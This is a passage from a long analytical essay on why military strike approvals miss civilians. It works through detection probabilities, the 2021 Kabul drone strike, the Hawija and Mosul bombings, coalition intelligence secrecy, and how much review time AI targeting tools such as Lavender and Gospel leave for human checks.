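An unwatched house and an opaque roof are coverage gaps, while the child in the courtyard is a miss. The teenager appears on the screen but is misclassified, so his presence adds to the case for a strike.

Khan's *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), a New York Times study of the American military's casualty files, gives examples of all three errors. Aerial video often fails to show people inside buildings, under trees or beneath the covers that shade market stalls. In February 2017, video showed people on a pavement in West Mosul before a strike on a nearby car, but nobody mentioned them in the messages sent before the strike. An air-support coordinator had identified the car as a car bomb, but it was carrying a couple and their two children. In Ramadi in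 2015, American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position and struck the building. Analysts who later reviewed the grainy video on a 62-inch screen concluded that the object was a child.

### What it means to see nobody

Suppose there is a 30% chance, before anyone looks, that a family is in K.'s house, and that a drone would detect a family there 40% of the time. Out of 100 such houses, 30 would have a family inside. The drone would detect 12 of those families and miss 18. It would also detect nobody at the 70 empty houses. The approver would therefore read "No civilians observed" for 88 houses, and 18 of those, about 20%, would have a family inside.

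The observation is useful, but it only lowers the chance that the family is in the house from 30% to 20%. If the family has five members, the expected number of civilians in the house is still about one.

| Chance of detecting the family if present | Chance they are there when nobody is seen |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

If the family stays inside, a camera that cannot see indoors belongs in the top row. The chance that a family is there depends on both the detection rate and the starting chance, but the approver's screen shows neither. If displaced relatives have been moving into the neighbourhood and the starting chance is 60%, there is still a 47% chance that a family is there after the same drone sees nobody.

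A second look helps only if it could reveal something new. If each look independently has a 40% chance of detecting a family that is present, a second look that finds nobody lowers the probability that a family is there from 20% to 13%, and a third lowers it to 8%. But the 40% may be the share of families who go outside during the day. The first look would then have already detected those families, and more hours of the same video would leave the probability at 20% because the other families stay inside.

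### Estimating how many people two teams missed

When two teams search the same area separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many people neither team found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 people, another finds 15, and 12 people are on both lists. The team with the longer list found 12 of the other team's 15, or 80%. If it also found 80% of everyone present, there are 25 people in all:

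20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The two lists contain 23 different people between them, so the estimate implies that two more escaped both teams.

This method works only if the people on one team's list are no easier for the other team to find than anyone else. If ten more people are hiding in a cellar where neither team can see them, the true total is 35, but the two lists stay the same and the formula still gives 25. A less severe underestimate occurs when people in the open are easy to spot and people in doorways are hard, because both teams find the easy ones and the overlap is large. Two teams that watch the same video both miss anyone it doesn't show. Matching mistakes can make the estimate too high. If the teams recognise only 10 of the 12 shared people as the same, it rises to 30.

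The formula is no help at K.'s house if both teams report nobody, because it would divide zero by zero. It is more useful for learning how much a team or a detector tends to miss across many places. (Testers can also sample the data a system discarded, which a later section covers.)

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 civilians. American forces expected another attack and had repeatedly received intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. According to a briefing by U.S. Central Command (2021), as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State when such a car arrived. The strike team followed the car for about eight hours. General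 Kenneth McKenzie, then head of the command, said the team had been convinced the area was clear of civilians. The team had reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it.

The drones watched the courtyard for very little of those eight hours. By McKenzie's timeline, the car backed into the compound at 4:51 p.m. and the missile hit it at 4:53. He mentioned no earlier surveillance of that compound. An approver told only that drones had watched for eight hours could easily have assumed they had watched the place where the missile would land.

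The strike team misclassified the men it saw as militants. The driver worked for an aid organisation, and according to Common Dreams the Americans mistook his water containers for explosives. The team also missed at least one child who was in view. When it reviewed the video after reports of civilian casualties, it found a few "partially obscured forms" moving briefly in the compound. There was probably a coverage gap too, as other children may have been out of the camera's sight.

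Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led an independent investigation. He interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and reconstructed the events without relying on earlier reviews. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of his classified report, lists execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief. He found no violation of law but concluded that the team had misjudged who was in the target area.

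Said told reporters that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," he said of the strike team, according to CBS News. But The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* quotes him as saying that the child was "100 percent not obvious", even to an image analyst. The reviewers could replay the video and already knew that children had died. A careful analyst watching live might have missed the child, so the approver should not assume that live analysts see everything a later review finds.

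Anyone who noticed something also had to tell the strike team. The teams operating the drones could give it context only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Said recommended better information sharing, a person on each strike team to argue against its conclusions, and a review of how teams check for civilians.

McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* contrasts this with Said's conclusion that the short timeline made careful intelligence work difficult. The team had most of a day to study the car but only about two minutes to find out who was in the courtyard.

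### The New York Times study of casualty files

Few strikes receive as much scrutiny as the one in Kabul. To examine a broader set, Khan and The New York Times used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

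The newspaper's reporters also visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the precise impact area and people who had been there. The reporters checked the casualties against death certificates, identity cards and hospital records.

| | Pentagon files | Sites visited |
|---|---|---|
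| Cases in which failure to detect civilians was a factor | About 20% | 37% |
| Share of deaths and injuries in those cases | Slightly under 20% | Nearly 75% |
| Cases that involved misidentification | 4% | 17% |
| Cases with children among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |

Part of the difference may come from the reporters' choice of sites, since a strike that hit many people is easier to locate and leaves more witnesses. Their sample may therefore overstate how often the worst failures occur. But the military worked mostly from video, so its files would also tend to leave out people who never appeared on camera.

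Analysts sometimes concluded, after scans as short as 11 seconds, that no civilians were present. Before strikes that killed at least ten civilians in Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017, they had one minute of video of one supposed headquarters and less than two minutes of another, both in densely populated areas. Surveillance drones were scarce, especially during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

Analysts also misjudged how people behave under bombardment. Neighbours often crowded into one house for safety, but some files assume that residents would leave home when they heard aircraft, and treat this as evidence that a building was empty. In the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, about 200 villagers had been spending every night for a month in four houses far from the fighting. Villagers said drones had been flying overhead for weeks. American special forces bombed the houses in July 2016, believing they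 were staging areas for fighters. The military concluded that between seven and 24 civilians might have died, while The New York Times documented more than 120 civilian deaths.

The files cannot show how often "no civilians" is wrong, because each one starts with a report of harm. To find out, investigators have to visit strike sites whether or not anyone has reported harm there. Khan and a sociologist had earlier investigated 103 air strikes in a sample area of northern Iraq. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, they found that one strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. That figure includes strikes that killed civilians for any reason, not only because of a failure to detect them.

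### Reviewing a strike with the same video

A later review can correct a miss if the person is visible in the recording. In January 2017 a bomb partly collapsed a building in East Mosul where three families were sheltering. Eight people, some of them apparently children, were moving in the rubble when a second strike brought down the rest of the building. The strike team had reported no civilians, and in its assessment the military attributed this to the drone's angle, which it said had obscured the view. Reviewers later found the eight people in the imagery, and the military accepted that eight civilians had died.

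Drone video cannot show reviewers a family that was inside a house, because the roof hides them before the strike and the rubble hides their bodies afterwards. Suppose American forces had struck all 88 of the invented houses where the drone saw nobody, and reviewers had then relied on the same kind of video. They could have confirmed "no civilians" in every case, even though 18 of the houses had a family inside. The command's records would show no civilian casualties from these strikes, and future approvers would have more reason to trust the drone.

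Khan found that military reviewers regularly rejected reports of deaths because they saw no bodies on video. After another strike in Mosul that month, reviewers had 1 minute and 22 seconds of video from after the explosion and judged the report of casualties not credible, although sixteen civilians had died. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of follow-up by The New York Times. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed building because they feared a second strike, so a short video could end before anyone carried out the dead and wounded.

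Across the 1,311 assessments, investigators visited the site of a strike once and interviewed witnesses or survivors twice. Many units also investigated their own strikes. Captain Bill Urban, a Central Command spokesman, said that investigators might be unable to visit sites or interview people in hostile territory. That is a constraint during a battle, but it does less to explain why visits and interviews were so rare in places that reporters could reach later.

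People on the ground can explain who was in a building and why, which video rarely reveals. About 37% of the reports that the military judged credible came from earlier ground investigations by journalists or other organisations. In those cases, the military's death tolls roughly matched the outside reporting, but in the others The New York Times found nearly twice as many deaths as the military did. Witnesses can also forget or conceal things. The Times reporters left the wives and children of Islamic State fighters out of that comparison because information about them was hard to verify.

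Central Command's own investigation showed that analysts saw possible civilian casualties within minutes of the Kabul strike, according to Common Dreams. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) reports that the newspaper had to sue to obtain 66 partly redacted pages of the investigation report. The Intercept (2021) notes that journalists on the ground quickly contradicted the official account of who had died. Yet McKenzie did not publicly call the strike a mistake until 17 September, and the Department of Defense later conceded that the first reviews had not assessed all the facts accurately.

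### Longer observation and collateral-damage estimates

McKenzie denied that Kabul was typical. When no attack is imminent, he said, commanders have time to watch a target with several aircraft and study the pattern of life, meaning who comes and goes, and when. Khan says surveillance for planned strikes often lasts weeks or months. Staff then usually produce a collateral-damage estimate, a computer calculation of expected civilian casualties. Its inputs include the pattern of life, the population density, the weapon and the type of building. Including population density gives the estimate an advantage over a list of detections, because it can allow for people no camera has seen.

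Evidence also suggests that more care reduces harm. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents analysed by CNA, an American research organisation. In one, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected that they were planting a bomb. The crew had no urgent need to fire, so it moved to another angle and saw that the two were children. After CNA studied incidents in Afghanistan and commanders changed their guidance, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year. Lewis and Ilachinski attribute the fall to these changes and note that the risk per operation also fell where CNA could measure it.

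But most of the harm they examined was unanticipated. In about half the incidents in Afghanistan, the people the military attacked as the target were themselves civilians, although it had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. In other cases, civilians were indoors when staff made the estimate, or arrived after it. An estimate describes one moment, and the military has no standard process for checking whether anything relevant has changed since. The underlying model also depends on fairly settled conditions, which fighting disrupts. Above all, nobody calibrates these models against the results of actual strikes, so an approver cannot know how often an estimate of zero is wrong.

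Before a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, specialists reworked the weapon plan until their model predicted no civilian deaths. As many as 70 people died, mostly because explosives in the factory produced a far larger blast than expected. Dozens of displaced families had recently moved into abandoned buildings nearby, but the planners had listed a "shed" as the nearest civilian concern.

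Watching a target for longer also does little to protect people who arrive at the last moment. In more than half of the cases the military judged credible, someone entered the target area after the weapon was on its way. These cases accounted for only 10% of the acknowledged casualties, because each usually involved one or two people. Lewis and Ilachinski explain that drone operators often zoom in just before firing and lose sight of the surroundings. Some forces in Afghanistan switched to a wider view before deciding to fire.

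Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software that would alert operators when new people approach, or compare the images behind a collateral-damage estimate with more recent ones. Such tools could detect a pedestrian or an extra car outside a house, but not a family that stays inside. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that makes operators check a set of data sources for schools, hospitals and housing near a target. Users choose the sources, so the tool might have revealed the Minab school if users had included the school's website or business listings.

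Lewis is also one of Khan's sources, so CNA's work and the newspaper's study are not fully independent, although the site visits provided separate evidence.

### Estimating who remains from phone data

The 30% starting chance for K.'s house could come from an estimate of how many people remain in the area. In October 2023, Israeli officers showed journalists a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, each coloured by how many residents had left. Human Rights Watch (2024), which reviewed the press reports, says the system behind the map tracked more than a million phones, using the cell towers they connected to and other surveillance data. Officers said it helped them decide what actions the military could take in an area and which weapons to use.

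In network data, a phone that has lost power looks the same as one that has left the area. Suppose a block normally has 1,000 residents and 500 phones, and the network now detects 50. If the other phones left with their owners, about 100 people remain. But if half the phones still in the block have dead batteries, there are 100 phones and about 200 people. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity, its only power station had stopped working, and the phone network had suffered massive damage. These conditions would make a block look emptier than it was.

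Even a correct figure for a block does not show whether a particular house is empty. Gaza had about 2.2 million people before the war, or roughly 3,500 per block. A block that 90% of residents had left would still contain about 350 people, and they might be crowded into a few houses, as the villagers in Tokhar were. An approver who applied the block's average to every house would greatly underestimate the risk to civilians in the crowded ones.

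In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be related data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the data included population movements, the number of attacks, and population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. If the military started from those figures, its estimates were based on an outdated count.

Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used it. It also could not document when and where officers relied on the system, or what other intelligence they combined with it. The Israeli military had not answered detailed questions Human Rights Watch sent that May. Without an independent count of the people who remained in the blocks, outsiders can explain why the estimates might have been too low but cannot tell by how much.

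## What secrecy and coalition rules keep from the approver

An informant next door might have told a foreign intelligence service that a family is living in K.'s house, and the service might have filed the report under restrictions that bar the approver from reading it. The screen would still show "No civilians observed", and the approver would have no way of knowing that the report existed.

### How the rules divide one nomination

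To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance at its level, such as secret or top secret, and admission to any compartment it belongs to. A general may therefore be unable to read a report that a sergeant working with the informant behind it reads every day.

Originator control also lets the agency that produced a report decide who else may receive it. An analyst who lawfully holds the report cannot forward it, or repeat its contents in a new document, without that agency's permission. If a nomination combines reports from four agencies, staff may need permission from all four before showing the nomination to someone new.

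What a reader may see depends on nationality. Some American documents are marked NOFORN, which excludes all foreigners, and others list the countries that may see them. The United States shares most freely with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence group. Staff mark each paragraph separately, but the whole document takes the marking of its most restricted paragraph. United States Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015), on the Hawija strike discussed below, appears to carry NOFORN even though many of its paragraphs are marked for release to particular partners. Those partners could read their paragraphs only if somebody prepared a separate version without the restricted ones.

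One such version is the tearline, a part of a report written for wider distribution. The Dutch inquiry commission on Hawija (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025) quotes American policy, which requires a tearline to give the substance of the report "without identifying sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information". For example, a report that K.'s cousin heard K. giving orders might become "K. reportedly has a leadership role". The reader would not learn that the claim rests on one relative's memory of one conversation.

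Fusion makes this harder because a score combines material that different people are allowed to see. Suppose there are three independent reports that K. is a commander and one that he is not, all equally strong. Using the earlier likelihood ratio of five and starting probability of 10%, four readers could reach the following results.

| Reader | What the reader may see | Probability that K. is a commander |
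|---|---|---|
| Analyst with full access | Three reports in favour, one against | 74% |
| Lawyer outside the compartment that holds the contrary report | Three in favour | 93% |
| Commander | The analyst's score, without the reports | 74% |
| Ally who may see neither the contrary report nor one of the others | Two in favour | 74% |

The lawyer is more confident than the analyst because the lawyer has seen less of the evidence. The ally and the analyst agree on 74% only by coincidence, and the ally doesn't know that anybody disputes K.'s role. If these people met to discuss the nomination, they might not notice that they were judging different evidence.

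Staff could give everyone the analyst's 74%, but the lawyer and the ally couldn't reproduce it from the reports they can see. Showing the score with and without the secret report would be more informative, but a reader who saw the score fall from 93% to 74% could work out that someone had contradicted the claim and how much weight the software gave that person.

Disguising a source can also make one source look like two. If one agency's tearline attributes an intercepted call to "technical reporting" and another attributes the same call to "a sensitive source", a reader cannot tell that both describe the same conversation. A provenance record would settle this, but the originator usually removes it.

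### Why agencies withhold their sources

Secrecy has a strong justification here. If K. learns that someone in his household is informing on him, he may kill that person. If he learns that his phone is compromised, he can get rid of it, leaving the next approver with less evidence about him. A Dutch operations official told the commission that no intelligence service reveals its sources, because doing so would make them vulnerable.

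Allies also share only with partners they trust to keep secrets. An agency that showed a partner's report to an unauthorised lawyer might answer that lawyer's question better once, but then receive no more reports. The Netherlands withholds information too. Its deputy chief of defence told the commission that no other country gets access to everything the Dutch services know, and that a small country will never have enough intelligence of its own for an international conflict. A Dutch liaison officer said that by December 2014 the Netherlands had shared nothing with the coalition fighting Islamic State, and that its partners were waiting for it to do so.

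These reasons apply most strongly to names, places and technical methods. An approver mainly needs to know how many separate origins a claim has, how old the observations are and whether anyone disagrees. An agency can often release those facts without exposing anybody. Sometimes it can't, because "one source, present in the room on Tuesday" may be enough for K. to identify a cousin as the source.

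### What the Dutch could see before Hawija

In 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed Islamic State's car-bomb factory in Hawija, killing at least 70 civilians. Americans led the coalition and developed the target. Before the attack, a Dutch officer called the red card holder had to decide whether the mission complied with the law of war and the Dutch rules of engagement. He could refuse the mission on his country's behalf.

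The target package from the air operations centre in Qatar classified the factory as "Not Dual-Use", meaning that it had no civilian function. The Dutch could see only part of the intelligence behind this classification because the Netherlands is outside the Five Eyes. The senior Dutch representative at US Central Command told the commission that "Intel was intel and we trusted each other", and that he would not criticise or question the intelligence he saw.

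He also recalled a rule that a target needed at least three separate intelligence sources, and he believed Dutch practice required only two independent ones. The Dutch had to trust that the sources were separate, which they had not been in the Curveball case.

Access improved somewhat in the spring of 2015. Dutch officers in Qatar received tearlines, could see sharp imagery for missions they might fly, and sometimes read American material over a colleague's shoulder. One red card holder said the Americans occasionally suggested he read something in a corner, and that he could sometimes tell from their faces what they thought of a case. These favours were useful, but they depended on personal relations, and the officer could not know what information he had not been offered.

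The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) gives an earlier example in an addendum based on newly released documents. In October 2014, a Dutch officer in Qatar who was dealing with approval for another strike wrote that he had to assume the collateral-damage calculations were correct because he wasn't allowed to see them. Those calculations are meant to help an approver judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. It is unclear whether the same restriction applied to the Hawija strike eight months later.

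### What the Americans knew

The American investigation shows what fuller access might have revealed. When the agencies vetted the target, the CIA concurred "with comments". It confirmed a likely link to Islamic State, based on four human sources, but warned of possible collateral damage because the factory was next to a residential neighbourhood. An approver told only that the CIA had concurred would have missed the warning.

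Members of the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, later asked the government when that warning had reached the red card holder. The published parts of the American report don't show whether he saw it before the strike. He knew that the damage could exceed the official estimate, according to declassified Dutch documents obtained by Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war. So he had some reason for doubt even without the CIA's comment.

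The commission mainly concluded that the intelligence services had failed to notice the large quantity of explosives in the factory, so secrecy cannot explain everything that went wrong. Even with full access to American files, the Dutch could not have learned the quantity, because nobody knew it. But they might have learned how little the Americans knew about what was in the buildings, which would have been a good reason to hesitate about bombing them so close to homes.

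The collateral-damage method did not cover secondary explosions, in which a bomb sets off explosives stored at the target. American guidance left commanders to consider that extra risk. In the Hawija strike, the visible shock wave travelled more than 750 feet, and the residential area began about 500 feet away. The investigator noted that strikes on 13 similar facilities had caused no comparable damage, and he judged the strike lawful and the target development sound.

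The commission was more critical. It concluded that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk, given the limited intelligence and the nearby homes, because he considered it important to destroy the factory. It also found that both the Dutch and the Americans should have known that people lived in the industrial zone itself. These findings are compatible with the investigator's account of the procedures, because staff can correctly follow a procedure that leaves out the main danger.

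### A gap the Dutch had chosen

The commission found that the Dutch had relied on trust to assess the legality of coalition strikes, and that their intelligence position in Iraq had been structurally inadequate. The Dutch were partly responsible for this. The Americans had expected partners to bring legal and intelligence experts to the operations centre, but the Netherlands sent a red card holder and a liaison officer without a military lawyer or anyone from its military intelligence service, the MIVD, to help them. The commission called this a deliberate risk.

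The MIVD had warned the chief of defence in October 2014 that Dutch officers could not see the data behind American intelligence. Its plan for a stronger position would have required dozens of extra full-time posts, several million euros, and nine months to a year to get the right people in place. The government had already fixed the size of the mission, and moving staff from elsewhere would have weakened other missions. MIVD staff joined the targeting work in Qatar only in mid-2016.

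The commission also found no sign that anyone had worked out beforehand what intelligence the Netherlands would need, or had taught its officers how to weigh Five Eyes reports. Both would have cost far less than dozens of posts. Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026) reports that the Dutch defence minister apologised in Iraq in January 2026 for what he called an error based on "inaccurate intelligence". That phrase describes the American side of the failure better than the Dutch side.

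Information also moved slowly after the strike. The Americans completed their investigation in September 2015, but the Dutch received the report only in January 2016, after pressing for it. The Dutch had some of the evidence all along. Their defence ministry told the commission that video from the morning after the strike had been overwritten, but found it at an air base in March 2025. The video showed destroyed and badly damaged homes that did not appear in the short edited video the commission had seen.

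### A warning that arrived late at Deir ez-Zor

Contrary information can fail to reach the people in charge even when whoever has it wants to share it. On 17 September 2016, coalition aircraft bombed fighters near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria, believing they belonged to Islamic State. A US military investigation published that November concluded the fighters were probably aligned with the Syrian government. It attributed the mistake largely to human factors, including confirmation bias.

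Russia, Syria's ally, called the coalition on a hotline meant to prevent clashes between their forces, but the caller waited for his usual contact instead of giving the message to the officer on duty. During the 27-minute delay, the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes. It stopped the attack after the message got through. An agreement to give urgent warnings to whoever answered could have got the message to the commander sooner, but wider access to secret files would not have.

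### Ways to let an approver know more

At Hawija, the Dutch needed a way to test American claims without obtaining every American secret. Four remedies could help, but all of them still require trust.

| Remedy | What the approver learns | What the approver still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A cleared reviewer with full access | Whether someone who has read everything supports the strike | The reviewer's judgement, and that the access really was full |
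| Questions to the originator | Answers to particular doubts | That the answers are complete |
| A summary that counts sources and declares what is missing | How broad the evidence is, and where the gaps are | The originator's count and description |
| A national right to refuse | Nothing new | All the intelligence, if the approver accepts |

A cleared reviewer helps the most, because that person can compare the original reports and discover that two disguised sources are the same. The commission says MIVD officers were capable of judging the quality of intelligence used in targeting, including Five Eyes intelligence. But the Americans might not have given a Dutch reviewer access to every compartment. An American reviewer could have had wider access but would have been checking the work of colleagues. A reviewer may also be unable to tell the approver the reasons for an objection, so the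 two should agree beforehand on how to treat an unexplained objection, and the safest rule is to delay the strike.

Asking questions takes much less effort, but somebody has to think of them. The Dutch defence staff's inquiry report, *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), examined a Dutch strike on 22 March 2016 on a university building in Mosul that the coalition had identified as an Islamic State headquarters. Red card holders could put questions to the people who developed a target, and a question could lead to new intelligence collection. A Dutch lawyer was working in Qatar by then, but nobody asked any questions because the intelligence package looked complete and resembled those for earlier targets.

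The strike probably killed seven civilians. The inquiry concluded that the building had most likely been housing, and that the coalition had wrongly treated it and the building next door as a single target, although a wall separated them. The intelligence cut-off was 1 February, 50 days before the strike. A fixed list of questions for every target would have helped more than a right to ask about gaps, because a tidy package gives the approver no reason to ask. The list could include the date of the latest observation, which reveals nothing about the source and could have led to a fresh look at the building.

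The originator may also decline to answer. After receiving Central Command's formal reply in September 2025, the defence staff's inquiry sent it further questions about Mosul, and had no answer when the inquiry reported in January 2026. An approver can't wait months for a reply, as an investigation can, so they need to decide in advance whether silence counts as a "no".

A better summary would spare approvers having to ask. For K. it might read: "The claim has two separate origins, the latest from 3 March. One contrary report has been withheld. An officer who has read it still supports the nomination." This gives the approver a reason to request a reviewer or a delay, without naming the informant. The originator could still miscount the origins, for instance because two agencies have unknowingly recruited the same man, or describe a damaging report too mildly. The summary has to state whether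 the withheld material supports or contradicts the claim, because a standard line saying that some material has been withheld would be of little use if it appeared on every nomination.

A right to refuse lets a country stay out of a strike it cannot assess. The right is more than a formality because the red card holder answers to national commanders, not the coalition's. The Dutch also had some influence over how they carried out a mission. At Hawija they moved the attack from nine in the evening to midnight, which the commission considered careful. But an officer who sees only a convincing summary has no particular reason to refuse. The right is more useful when the officer also asks questions, because the coalition then has to answer them if it wants the aircraft.

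It also matters who has the right to abort a mission. A former defence minister told parliament that the pilot at Hawija could have aborted over concerns about the risks, but the commission found that the pilot had no say, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

One country's refusal also does not protect the people near the target. Airwars learned that at least one other ally had declined the Hawija strike because of the available intelligence, but the attack still went ahead. A coalition could tell each red card holder whether another country had already refused the same target, and why. That would not expose an informant, though the ally might object to having its refusal known.

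## How long an independent check takes and when there is time for it

An approver who is allowed to question or refuse a nomination still needs time to do so. To check the nomination of K., the invented militant, someone would have to listen to the 3 March call again, ask the informant who else uses the phone, and find out who lives in the house. That could take several people most of a day, and other nominations would keep arriving while they worked.

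### Three kinds of check

Staff use the word "review" for three very different amounts of work. The quickest is reading the summary, which takes seconds or minutes. A reviewer can notice a missing date, or a map pin in a different town from the one in the text, but won't find an error by rereading if the summary is internally consistent.

Opening the sources takes much longer. The best public figures come from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Kern (2023) writes in *Organic Software Development* that analysts there used to reread all the available intelligence on each target about every two years, and that one folder could take up to two weeks. In 2021 a team led by Kern built a database that alerts analysts to new reports and edits. The analysts then decide whether each change affects the target's function, importance, vulnerability, critical parts or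 nearby civilian concerns. In the first six months they spent an average of 45 minutes per folder, and the command could review every target once a year.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. It compares the upper end of the old range, two weeks, with a new average of 45 minutes, and Kern says the command's leaders didn't know how long the old reviews took. The task also changed, because analysts now concentrate on what is new. If a school moves into a building and no agency reports anything new about the building, the database has no change to flag.

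The third kind of check is collecting fresh evidence. Extra reviewers do little to speed it up, because somebody has to wait for a satellite pass, a free drone or an informant's reply. From 2017 onwards, American staff refreshed several thousand outdated North Korean targets, which required clear new satellite images and other kinds of intelligence and took more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times. If "several thousand" means 3,000 and the work took exactly a year, they refreshed about eight targets a day. At that rate, refreshing the 1,000 targets that American forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran would have taken about four months. The comparison is rough because staff may have refreshed some of the Iranian records already and could have put more people on the rest.

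### What one day allows

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a command receives 1,000 nominations a day and has 20 reviewers, who each work a ten-hour shift without a break. If one reviewer checks each nomination, they have 200 hours in total, or 12 minutes per nomination. If opening the sources and making a few enquiries takes four hours per nomination, the checks take 4,000 hours a day and require 400 reviewers.

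| Time per nomination | Comparable to | Reviewers needed for 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | A glance at the summary | 1 |
| 12 minutes | A careful reading of the summary | 20 |
| 45 minutes | Strategic Command's average with software | 75 |
| 4 hours | Opening the sources and asking questions | 400 |
| 100 hours | Two working weeks on one folder | 10,000 |

Twelve minutes per nomination is optimistic. If two people check each nomination separately, each has six minutes. Nominations also arrive unevenly, and a backlog forms whenever they come in faster than the reviewers can check them. If the 20 reviewers spent 45 minutes on each, they would complete about 267 a day and leave about 733 waiting or unchecked.

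Commands can't easily hire 380 more people either. Sorrell's *Modernizing Army Target Development* reports persistent gaps in the US Army's capacity to develop targets, partly because the work requires certified staff. Meanwhile, militaries want to identify more targets. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 a day. Checking that many at four hours each would take 1,200 reviewers.

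### What the reported speeds measure

Maven cut the time needed for much of the target-list work before the Iran campaign from hours to minutes. But that work included judging how well each target served the operation's aims, which is a different task from confirming that the target is what its record describes.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has made a larger claim. In an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the Iraq war of 2003 took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, the labour per target fell from between one and three working weeks to about four minutes, assuming ten-hour days without a day off. Sankar's company sells the software, and he gave no error rates. His figure of 50 to 100 people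 is also far below the 2,000 in the army's own account of targeting in 2003, so the two probably cover different tasks.

Estimates for Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes targets, are just as loose. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the Israeli academic Tal Mimran says a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. That is 60 to 120 officer-days per target. In an account published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, he said 20 to 30 officers would need about 300 days to produce around 200 targets, or 30 to 45 officer-days each. In both accounts, Gospel suggests about 200 targets in less than two weeks.

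These figures measure how quickly staff can produce targets and don't include time spent looking for errors. Slow production involved some checking that nobody listed as a separate step, because an officer who spends weeks building a case reads the reports along the way and may notice that two of them conflict. When software assembles the case in minutes, that reading happens only if someone does it as a separate step.

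Faster software could also make more time for checks. American air planners work to a 72-hour cycle, with about 24 hours for developing and nominating targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that staff have done most of this work in spreadsheets and slides, which were very hard to keep consistent. Mismatched versions can lead to civilian deaths or strikes on friendly troops. If software removes the need to retype information from one file to another, commanders can have their staff spend the saved hours checking sources or nominating more targets.

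### The claim of 20-second reviews

The most disputed review time concerns Lavender, the Israeli database that scores people as possible militants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that intelligence officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises the magazine's other findings, including that Lavender had selected more than 30,000 people with minimal human input and that officers went ahead although about 10% of its selections were wrong.

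If these figures are right, one officer could have cleared all 30,000 names in 17 ten-hour shifts. Spending four hours on each name would have taken 12,000 shifts. About 3,000 of the names would have been errors, and checking the target's sex could have revealed few of them. That check might reveal that a man had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that Lavender's output "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, describe such tools as a very preliminary part of the process. They say the recommendations go to a "target room", where legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyse them more carefully.

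Both accounts could be partly true, since an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name that others then examine at length. But the magazine's sources said the 20 seconds came just before authorisation, which leaves little time for a later review. In *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza* (Serhan, 2024), Israeli officers also say they sometimes defer to programs that suggest targets. The magazine relied on anonymous officers, and the defenders' general description of the procedure does not show how often staff followed it. Records of how long the target room spent on each name, and how many names it rejected, would settle much of the dispute.

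### Four ways to make room for checks

Staff can do much of the checking before a war. The 20 reviewers in the earlier example could spend four hours on each of 1,000 fixed targets over 20 working days, but only 12 minutes on each if all 1,000 arrived on one day. Advance verification suits bridges, bases and factories, but has limited use for vehicles that will move. It also takes up satellite time, since a satellite photographing one country's old targets cannot photograph something else. Kern notes that the Joint Staff does not require commands to maintain targets after developing them, so a short-staffed command may drop this work first.

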